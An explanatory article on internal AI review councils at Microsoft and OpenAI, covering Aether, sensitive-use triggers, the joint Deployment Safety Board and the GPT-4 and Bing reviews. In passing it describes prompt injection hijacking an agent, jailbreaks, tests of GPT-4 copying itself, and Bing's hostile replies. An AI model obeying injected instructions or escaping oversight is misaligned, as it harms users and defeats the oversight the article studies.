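# Internal ethics and release review councils at large AI companies

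## What an internal review council is and how a review runs

Several of the largest AI companies have an internal review council, a standing body of staff from several departments that judges whether AI projects, releases or sales should go ahead. Companies call these bodies committees, boards, offices or advisory groups, and their names don't reliably show how much power they have. Google gave an early description of its process in December 2018. A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment of each project, and its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

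Most of a council's work is release review, the check that a model or product must pass before people outside the development team can use it. This work has become more formal over time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the earlier studies, ethics work usually began with a single employee who cared about it, while studies from 2023 onward describe specialized jobs and set procedures. But the reviewers are still employees, and the executives who want a product on the market also control the reviewers' budgets and jobs. It is therefore unclear whether a council can restrain its own company, and the answer may differ between companies.

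### Bodies that resemble a review council

An outside advisory panel consists of people the company does not employ. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was one, and Google closed it a week after announcing it, amid protests over who was on it. Axon, which makes tasers, lost nine of the eleven members of its panel when it announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares outside panels with bodies made up of staff. An outside panel can have a contract that makes its decisions enforceable, as Meta's Oversight Board does for posts on Facebook and Instagram. A staff body has no such contract, and management can dissolve it, but its members know the product and whom to ask about it. Either kind of body may be called a "council". According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, OpenAI's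 planned "Frontier Risk Council" is an advisory group of cyber defenders and security practitioners brought in to work with OpenAI's teams.

A committee of the board of directors sits above management. Directors can replace a chief executive, which no review council can do, but many of them work part-time and depend on management for information. Some boards have no committee for this work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 scoring exercise, marked Anthropic down for lacking a designated risk committee, though it also quotes Anthropic's promise that its chief executive would inform the board before going ahead with a deployment.

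The third related group is test teams, which attack a system or measure what it can do and hand the results to somebody else. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tries to make products misbehave as a hostile user would, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. OpenAI had a Preparedness team that monitored catastrophic risks until the company dissolved it and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A test team may belong to the same department as the reviewers, but it produces findings rather than decisions.

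### The steps of a review

The example that runs through these steps is invented. A product team at a large AI company wants its assistant to copy a user's voice from thirty seconds of recorded speech, so that someone losing the power of speech to illness can go on talking in something like their own voice. (Voice features do reach real reviewers. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 77% of the cases on which Microsoft's sensitive-use team advised in 2024 concerned generative AI, and gave voice in the Copilot assistant as an example.)

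A review begins with intake, when reviewers learn that a project exists. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains that employees answer a few factual questions and are then routed automatically to the requirements for their level of risk. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, describes a looser arrangement in which any team can ask for advice and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. A questionnaire relies on honest answers from the team that wants to launch. Reviewers who look for projects themselves can find one that nobody filed, but only if they have time. In the invented case, the team files its form and states that the feature will process recordings of real people.

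That answer may meet a trigger, a condition that makes a review compulsory. Microsoft has three triggers for what it calls sensitive uses of AI, covering those that could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use. The voice feature meets the injury condition because, although helping patients speak is harmless, a criminal could use a copied voice to convince a parent that their child has been kidnapped. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of every sensitive use. A trigger can also be much broader. Engineers interviewed for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) described a rule that every Microsoft team needed approval from a Deployment Safety Board before releasing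 any feature built on a language model, however mild. The broader trigger leads to far more reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and a little over 450 of sensitive uses.

Next the reviewers gather evidence, much of it from the product team itself. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At the companies with settled procedures, product teams submitted risk assessments, fairness measurements and comparisons with benchmarks, and some senior leaders read them closely enough to ask whether the data had been cherry-picked. Microsoft's account of its image generator MAI-Image-1 describes the kind of testing that can produce this evidence. Testers first ran the model without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures.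 They then switched on filters for prompts and images and tested the model with an internal collection of hostile prompts, followed by a public benchmark. A last round on child safety found that an innocent request, such as people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even when the prompt hadn't asked for them. The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures. For the voice feature, testers try to copy a stranger's voice from a voicemail greeting and from a podcast, and they succeed with the podcast.

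Reviewers then consult people with expertise they lack. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* lists internal specialists in security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences, as well as the company's employee resource groups, which reviewers ask about cultural context. In the example, a security engineer warns that some banks identify customers by voice. The obvious safeguard is to make each user read a consent sentence aloud, but a group of disabled employees points out that this would exclude patients who have already lost their speech, the people the feature is for.

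The reviewers then decide by a method that Google, in its summary, compares to case law, because reviewers apply precedents and a new decision can become one. Suppose the invented company once allowed a film-dubbing tool to copy actors' voices only with each actor's consent. The reviewers follow that ruling and approve the feature for the assistant.

Approval comes with conditions. The team must build the consent check before launch, with a route through a speech clinic for patients who can no longer speak, and must put an inaudible mark in the audio. A tool that would let banks detect copied voices can wait for a later release. Ahlawat and colleagues found this division in practice, with essential changes required before launch and slower ones given lower priority. The deferred items are the greater concern because product teams plan in periods of two weeks to three months, and work that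 does not fit tends to be postponed repeatedly. At one company with well-defined release procedures, a researcher called in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Escalation means passing a hard case from the first reviewers to a more senior body. At Google, this happens when a decision might affect several products. In the example, the sales department wants to license the voice technology to call centers. The reviewers send that request to a council of executives, who know more about the whole business and are also responsible for its revenue.

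Checks continue after launch. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, to a preview program in March 2026 and to customers generally in June, so that problems would appear while it had fewer users. Later changes can require another review. The engineers in *Beyond the Comfort Zone* had to resubmit a feature whenever they changed its underlying model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, lists serious incidents and further training that materially changes a model's capabilities as examples of grounds for a new risk assessment. The invented voice feature is first released to patients at a few clinics. Six months later, a new speech model needs only five seconds of audio, so the team has to file for review again.

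### Use review and model review

In a use review, such as the one for the call-center request, reviewers decide whether a particular customer or product may do a particular thing. In a model review, such as the one for the new speech model, they decide whether a model is safe to release at all.

From about 2016 to 2021, most reviews were use reviews, because most commercial AI systems did one job. Google had carried out more than 100 reviews by the end of 2018, and 9to5Google quoted the company as saying they weighed best and worst cases "for each product and deal". The reviews led Google to put a general-purpose facial recognition service on hold. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes how Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras. In both cases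 a reviewer could picture who would use the system and on whom. Microsoft's 2026 report similarly describes assessments of older machine learning as covering a single model, its training data and "a defined use case".

A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, has no defined use case, so the same subscriber can ask it for a sermon or for malware. If it can give real help with a biological weapon, that danger exists wherever the model is available, and a list of approved customers offers little protection once millions of people have access. Companies therefore began to review the model itself and to tie safeguards to its level of capability. They set these requirements out in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's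 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability cannot be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development. Microsoft also reviews models, including every flagship model it adds to its Azure OpenAI Service, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

Use review did not shrink when this happened. Microsoft has handled about 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, and nearly a quarter of them came in the year to June 2026. Model review dominates in the sense that it now deals with the largest risks and is the subject of most of the public disputes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, so a model review that covers only the release comes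 too late for problems that arise during that time.

### Members, trigger, power and reporting line

Councils differ mainly in four features, including who their members are and what triggers a review. The members matter because people tend to notice the harms they were trained to notice. In the invented case, disabled employees were the ones who saw what was wrong with the consent sentence. The trigger determines how much of the company's work the council sees. If it is narrow, a risky project can go unreviewed without anyone breaking a rule.

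The third feature is power, which can be advisory or binding. Executives may reject an advisory decision, while a binding one stops the project until the body approves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory. It reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out. OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Those were the rules of April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that another version was in preparation. The Microsoft approval that the engineers described was binding on product teams. However, Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's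 decisions legally binding on its company. A refusal gets its force from the company's own rules, which its executives can change. Members can also resign or try to raise a public outcry.

A council can fail to stop a launch in two ways that are easy to confuse. A bypass is a release or test that goes ahead without a review the company's own rules required. For example, the voice team switches the feature on for one telephone company's customers and files the form afterwards. An override is an executive decision to proceed after reviewers have objected. Where the council is advisory, an override breaks no rule, so critics of such councils object to the rules themselves. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

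The last element is the reporting line, the chain of managers who decide a reviewer's budget, pay and job. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had been laid off, and one said that such teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". The interviews also show that backing from a senior executive who cared about the issue could get a safeguard into a release against the wishes of the product's leaders.

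### What outsiders can know

Companies almost never publish a council's minutes or votes, so outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence, most commonly company statements. These are fairly reliable about a council's formal structure, but the company chooses which cases to describe, and a count of reviews leaves out projects that were never reviewed. When Google announced its first 100 or so reviews, Business Insider reported that they did not include Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that was probably the company's most disputed project at the time.

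Leaked documents and former employees' accounts can contradict the official version, but they usually show a single meeting or message, chosen by someone with a reason to release it. Court testimony is better in one respect, since witnesses speak under oath and face hostile questions. The main recent source is the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which opened in Oakland in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified. Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, whose testimony the local news site Piedmont Exedra covered. Still, each side calls the witnesses who help its case, and lawyers ask about what matters to the lawsuit, which may not include how a review ran.

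Academic researchers have no lawsuit to win, and they promise interviewees anonymity, which encourages frankness but hides which company is being described. Many of the staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues admitted that they had little insight into how product teams made final decisions. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Five of that review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

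*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists more conclusive evidence that an auditor would seek: unredacted minutes, releases that went ahead despite documented concerns or dissent, and instances in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. Without such records, one well-documented override still proves that executives at that company can and do overrule their reviewers, but years without a reported override are only weak evidence that they don't.

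## Microsoft's Aether committee and Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft had an internal review council before Google or IBM did. Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether, which is short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews, dates Microsoft's ethics committee to 2017, while Microsoft's 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI* gives 2016. According to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website, he and Smith founded the committee in 2016, but its first year was 2017.

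In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, and users coached it into posting racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline within a day. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes Aether as part of the company's response, which was to involve more kinds of people in developing its products. Horvitz's history of the committee does not mention Tay, so it is unclear how much the episode influenced the founders. The rules Aether later wrote do address the kind of deliberate abuse that made Tay fail, because they require reviewers to consider misuse as well as intended use.

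Aether's members came from engineering, sales and research, with one from the Office of the Chief Economist. It also included experts in ethics, law and policy. The sales staff mattered because many risky projects begin as customer requests. Natasha Crampton, who now leads the Office of Responsible AI, was Aether's chief counsel.

By 2020 Aether had working groups on sensitive uses, bias, explaining a model's reasoning, reliability and safety, how people work with AI, and engineering practice. Much of their output was software, including Fairlearn, which lets developers measure whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others and reduce the difference, and InterpretML, which helps them understand why a model made a prediction. In 2019 another Aether project looked for ways to certify where a picture or video came from, and it contributed to an industry standard for labeling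 media.

Aether also studied new technologies before their release. In *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, Horvitz (2022) summarized a study of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code. The study group warned that Copilot could introduce security holes, help criminals produce large amounts of malware, leak information and lead programmers to trust it too much. The group made more than 30 requests, and Microsoft added safety features and closer monitoring. A similar study of GPT-4 gave the product teams guidance months before general release, when changes are easier to make. Both studies were advisory, and the source for both is Horvitz, who chaired the committee that ran them.

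### Who advises and who decides

At first Aether handled cases itself. Its sensitive-uses group proposed the criteria for review in 2017, judged the cases that met them, and took the hardest to the full committee. The committee could take cases to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and their trade-offs. In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the review program. Microsoft describes the office, Aether and the senior leadership team as its three central bodies, and its 2026 transparency report adds a Responsible AI Council to that list.

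| Body | Who is on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aether | Researchers and other experts from across the company | Advises executives, the Office of Responsible AI and engineering teams |
| Office of Responsible AI | Permanent staff under Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer | Writes the company's rules for AI and runs the sensitive-use reviews |
| Responsible AI Council | Corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer | Oversees the program at quarterly meetings |
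| Senior leadership team | Microsoft's top executives | Makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases |

The office's main rules are in the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite it in the year to September 2026. Product teams must follow the standard but may ignore Aether's advice. The senior leadership team makes the final decisions, so it can also override the office.

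The council's position is more awkward because its members are responsible for the products that the rules slow down. They include the vice presidents who represent engineering and sales, and Scott is also Microsoft's executive vice president of AI. These executives can make their own divisions comply, which a small central office might struggle to do.

A similar problem exists lower in the company. The office relies on "Responsible AI Champs", employees in engineering and sales teams who advise their colleagues and escalate difficult cases. Microsoft's training material says they focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". Champs are nominated by their own leaders and do this work in addition to their full-time jobs. A champ who raises an objection may therefore be objecting to the plans of the manager who decides the champ's pay. A committee of the board of directors sits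 above all these bodies and hears regularly from the people who run the program.

### The triggers and a police request

A case goes to the sensitive-use reviewers when it meets at least one of three triggers: effects on legal status or life opportunities, risk of injury, and effects on human rights. Microsoft's examples are, respectively, a system that decides who gets healthcare first, a safety alert system in a factory, and a camera system in a public place that could affect people's freedom to assemble. Horvitz's version of the first trigger includes immigration, guardianship and disability under legal status, and credit, education, jobs, housing and insurance under opportunities.

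Horvitz calls the definition remarkably stable, but Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training course for other organizations, gives a narrower version of the opportunities trigger. That version covers AI that might directly result in the denial of a service. A system that only moved patients down a waiting list could escape review under this wording. Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses, which carry fixed limits, and bars its employees from deploying another company's AI application for any of them.

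The course follows a real case through the process. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee entered all three uses in the company's reporting tool. A Responsible AI Champ then worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the account team and the agency to assess the risks. At this stage, reviewers also look for an earlier decision that would settle the matter. The reviewers escalated all three uses to Aether's sensitive-uses group, which still judged cases at that time.

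The group ruled on each use separately. It refused to allow face recognition in traffic stops because the technology makes more mistakes with women and minorities, roadside conditions are hard to control, and a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. For the prisons, it allowed a trial version with safeguards to keep people in control. The agency had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft and come back before using the system for anything else. A case could go from there to the full committee and then to the senior leadership team, but nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that this one did.

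Microsoft explained its objections, and the agency dropped the traffic-stop plan. The case resembles the California police request that Microsoft turned down, though the course does not identify the agency. The review changed what Microsoft was willing to sell, but the refusal was never tested by a customer who insisted or a sales executive who took the customer's side. It was also provisional, because the group called the use premature and so left room to approve it once the technology improves. Although the reviewers consulted the agency, Microsoft does not mention anyone who spoke for the drivers or the prisoners.

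### Two years of debate over synthetic voices

Microsoft stood to lose more by holding back Custom Neural Voice, which many customers wanted, than by turning down part of one deal. The software can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. Crampton told Reuters that the sensitive-uses panel, whose members included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also make a politician appear to say things they never said. An Aether study had also warned of new kinds of fraud and impersonation.

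The panel approved a full release in February 2021, with conditions. Microsoft would verify that the person whose voice a customer wanted to copy had consented, and a team that included trained champs would approve purchases. Customers also had to apply for access and commit to Microsoft's principles. Klie (2022), in *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities*, reported that the company announced stricter guidelines in June 2022 to ensure that the speaker took an active part, and further limited which customers could use the service.

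The delay is stronger evidence of restraint than the conditions are, because two years is a long time to withhold the full release of a commercial product and outsiders cannot easily check how carefully Microsoft verifies consent. Still, the account of the debate comes from Crampton, whose office ran the program. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that ethics committees would be the best solution if they became transparent and independent, but he did not think this was realistic.

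### The caseload since 2019

The sensitive-uses team now receives too many cases to debate more than a few of them for two years. It handled about 450 submissions in the year to June 2026, or about nine a week, roughly twice the average for the earlier years. Over 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences.

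Microsoft breaks these 450 cases down by subject but does not say how many it refused. The products it describes in detail went ahead with changes.

Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, is one of them. It went to the sensitive-uses team because it can act for the user, a reason that isn't in the wording of the three triggers. The team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could hijack the agent. The developers then ran the tests themselves and added safeguards. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to rate an individual employee's performance.

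Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records, is an example of reviewers contributing more than filters. The product team, working with the Office of Responsible AI, saw that an accurate answer could still be dangerous if the user left something out. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, tried it before the first release. In both cases the reviewers seem to have improved the product, but we can't learn from either what happens when reviewers want to stop a product.

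In 2025 the office also started an Emerging Technologies program, which gives teams early guidance on abilities the rules do not yet cover, such as an assistant's long-term memory or its control of a computer.

### The Ethics and Society layoffs

In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team, which had worked with designers and engineers to build the company's AI principles into products. The dismissals were part of 10,000 job cuts across the company and came a month after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The technology newsletter Platformer, which first reported the dismissals, said that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and that a reorganization in October 2022 had cut it to about seven.

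Platformer had also obtained a recording of a meeting about the earlier reorganization. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. According to MSPoweruser's *Did Microsoft just kill its ethics and society team*, members of the team thought the company had become "less interested" in their work as it raced its rivals.

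Microsoft replied that it remained committed to developing AI safely. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and it thanked the dismissed team for its pioneering work. The reply has some merit, because Aether, the office and a third group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, all survived, and sensitive-use review continued. But the layoffs removed people who could notice problems early in a product's design, and a central office that handles hundreds of cases a year is poorly placed to do that.

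Before the launch of Bing Image Creator, the team had warned that the tool could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods, and had proposed blocking artists' names in prompts. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft began releasing the tool without adopting the proposal, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. If the employees are right, executives overrode the team, which had no power to stop a launch.

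Montgomery's remark matters more than the layoffs for judging the review system. Scott, one of the two executives he named as the source of the pressure, also co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI.

### The surveillance system on Azure

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review, conducted with help from an outside firm, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft then brought in the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In September Microsoft president Brad Smith announced that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure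 storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some services for a unit within the ministry.

Smith credited the Guardian in his announcement and did not mention any sensitive-use review. On the public evidence, the internal process played no part in discovering the surveillance. It is less clear whether the process should have caught it, because the sensitive-use triggers apply to AI and a storage contract may not meet them, even if the stored files are intercepted calls. Using AI services on intercepted calls would plainly meet the human rights trigger, but a review would start only if a Microsoft employee knew of the use and reported it.

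Microsoft also promises its cloud customers privacy, and its investigators examined the company's own business records rather than the ministry's files. Before a sale, a reviewer can ask what a customer intends to do but has little means of seeing what the customer does afterward. Smith's statement left unclear whether employees knew the purpose at the outset. If they knew and filed no report, they bypassed the review process, and if they did not know, the process failed because it depends on what customers choose to disclose.

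### Aether today and the review of Microsoft's own models

Aether appears to still give advice but to have no formal power over releases. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists it under research, alongside Microsoft Research, and Horvitz's website describes its current role as guidance on frontier topics. Microsoft's description of who runs the responsible AI program, in its 2026 report, names the council, division leaders, champs and the board, but not Aether.

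Microsoft now builds its own general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, which reached public preview in August 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company first published in February 2025 and revised a year later, applies to the most advanced of these models. It covers five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, escape from human control and harmful manipulation. (OpenAI has a separate document with the same name.)

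Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during and after the main training run, after later training, and again before deployment. Microsoft reasons that a model has to be good at science before it can be much help with a biological weapon, so weak models need no further tests. If a model shows frontier abilities, testers assess it more deeply. They try to draw out everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or training it further on the dangerous task, and then rate it low, medium, high or critical for a capability. They rate a model high on weapons if it gives meaningful help to an expert developing a new threat, or to someone with an ordinary science education developing a known one.

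Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with the usual safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, the company must add protections and retest the model until the rating falls to medium or below. It has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it and that the release can be secure. They must also judge whether the staff tried in good faith to find the limits of the model's abilities. The published rules do not name these officers or identify who writes the recommendation. They also do not specify what happens when reviewers advise against release, which in practice makes the reviewers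 advisory.

The promise to pause constrains the executives more because it depends on a rating rather than on their view of the business. But the ratings leave room for judgment because the thresholds are descriptions such as "meaningful uplift" rather than test scores. The February 2026 version has no thresholds yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and the chief responsible AI officer reviews any changes to it before Microsoft adopts them.

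Microsoft no longer treats a company's own checks as sufficient for the most advanced models. *AI Safety Can't Wait*, its December 2026 policy paper, called for a law requiring government tests before such models are released. Microsoft's framework also covers other companies' models if Microsoft retrains them using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Microsoft set up a separate review for the first release of OpenAI's frontier models, through a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI.

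## How the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board was set up

Microsoft's reviewers could judge what the company built with GPT-4, but they knew less about the model itself because OpenAI had trained it. Microsoft funded much of OpenAI's work, investing $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly $13 billion in total by late 2023. It also supplied the Azure supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and gained the right to use OpenAI's inventions in products such as Word and Outlook.

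According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI allowed each company to commercialize OpenAI's advanced technologies independently. The same model could therefore reach the public through either company. A flaw that OpenAI missed could turn up in Microsoft's products, and Microsoft might put a model into a search engine while OpenAI held it back for more testing. The companies set up a joint review council, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to examine the most capable models before release.

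### Thresholds, files and the 2021 date

Most of what is public about the board's procedure comes from Microsoft's reply to the British government, which asked AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds that triggered a review. The companies do not appear to have published these thresholds, but one could be the ability to write working malware without human help. Unlike the sensitive-use triggers, the thresholds applied whatever the model's intended use. The review had to happen before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product.

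Part of the board's job was capability discovery, or finding out what a new model can do, which developers often don't know in advance. In 2019 Dario Amodei, then a vice president at OpenAI, gave an early GPT model part of a computer program and asked it to finish the code. It did so almost immediately, and nobody could explain exactly how.

Teams at the two companies prepared the evidence, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience with earlier models. They documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through hostile testing and, where the companies thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. Like most internal reviewers, the board therefore relied on material from the people whose work it was judging. Microsoft alone then carried out a second review of the finished product, where it could add further safeguards and measure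 whether they worked.

Microsoft dated "the joint DSB's processes" to 2021 and presented them as an early step, well before any law required one. The date applies to the processes and not necessarily to the board, so an earlier body may have carried out the first reviews under another name. The date also relies on Microsoft's own account, which it wrote two years later to show a government its good practice.

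The date is still plausible. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched its Copilot coding assistant, an early commercial product built on an OpenAI model. Executives elsewhere in Microsoft protested that the tool's mistakes would damage the company's reputation, but GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, overruled them. Although these executives were not reviewers, the episode shows how much one division head could decide about an OpenAI model at that time.

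### The review of GPT-4

Microsoft told the British government that the board had reviewed "several frontier models," including GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and both companies tested it between then and its announcement on March 14, 2023.

OpenAI described its part of the work in the model's system card, a safety document it published with the release. It recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to look for dangerous behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that early versions were ineffective at this. The center did not have the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

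Microsoft's responsible AI staff were among the first to receive a copy of the model. One tester asked it to play a sexual predator talking to a twelve-year-old, and it did this so well that Sarah Bird, the head of responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards. These were hard to design because a parent may ask legitimate questions that resemble a predator's. Hundreds of workers chose the better answer from pairs, and their choices were used to train the model toward acceptable replies. Engineers also attached hidden instructions to users' prompts. They then had copies of the model prompt one another to say something improper, and revised the instructions whenever one did.

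This was serious testing, and some of it changed the model or the products built on it. The board's contribution is much less clear. Bird's order came from a manager inside Microsoft, and neither company appears to have published any condition the board imposed on GPT-4 or any date it changed. The board's review may have led the teams to do so much work, or the board may have collected the results of work they would have done anyway.

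March 2023 is also the wrong deadline for judging the review. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February, and the chatbot was already running on GPT-4, so the public met the model in a Microsoft product about five weeks before OpenAI announced it. Under the companies' own rule, the board should have finished before then. (Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India earlier still, and whether the board had approved that test later became a matter of dispute.)

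Microsoft's testers for Bing posed as both hostile and ordinary users. The company built partly automated tests for harmful answers, answers unsupported by their sources, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. It released the chatbot in stages, and limited the length of conversations after the launch, when long ones had produced hostile and erratic replies. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because it might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers.

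### Who sat on the board and what it could stop

Neither company appears to have published the board's membership or how it made decisions. In its reply to the British government, Microsoft named the two executives who chaired its Responsible AI Council but nobody on the joint board. "Joint" presumably means both companies had representatives. Their number and seniority are unknown, as is whether any worked on the products under review.

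The missing decision rule matters more than the missing names because it determines whether the board can delay a launch. Suppose Microsoft wants to add a new model to its spreadsheet program in March, but OpenAI's representatives want to keep testing until May. If each company has a veto, the launch waits. If the board is advisory, Microsoft can still launch in March under its commercial rights. If the board votes by majority, the result depends on how many seats each company has. Microsoft said the review was compulsory but did not say that a model needed the board's approval to launch.

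The agreement let each company commercialize the technology independently, but the companies could still have promised separately to wait for approval. The warning about Bing is better evidence of the board's power. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff advised caution and Microsoft went ahead, which suggests that OpenAI had no veto over Microsoft's products or chose not to use it. But the warning may have gone from one team to another without reaching the board. It also concerned a product, and the board may have had more power over the model.

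In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, engineers described a "Deployment Safety Board" that had to approve every language-model feature. This was probably Microsoft's own product review rather than the joint board, because the two companies are unlikely to have met over every small feature in products like Outlook. If so, the engineers' account is not evidence of whether the joint board could bind Microsoft or OpenAI.

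### A partner as a reviewer

The usual problem with internal review is that managers who want to launch a model control the reviewers' careers. The main argument for a joint board is that it reduces this problem, because OpenAI's managers don't control the careers of Microsoft's reviewers. Microsoft also had its own reasons for caution, since it sells to governments, banks and hospitals, and its chatbot Tay had failed. Unlike an outside advisory panel, Microsoft had engineers who could examine the model, and it ran the computers that the model needed.

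The board's weakness was that both companies made money from a release. By 2023 Microsoft had planned a line of Copilot assistants around GPT-4, so a long delay would have hurt Microsoft as the reviewer as much as OpenAI as the developer. The two companies also sold competing chatbots, which might have made them somewhat more skeptical of each other's releases. However, a company that objects to a competitor's launch may be protecting its own sales, and the competitor will suspect this.

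Microsoft's public promises about OpenAI's models were also weaker than those about its own. In voluntary commitments dated July 19, 2023, Microsoft (2023) said it would write a safety plan before training a highly capable model of its own and have outside experts test the model before release. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it promised to refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI made available. Microsoft did test GPT-4 itself, as the work on Bing shows, but the commitment offered customers only OpenAI's results.

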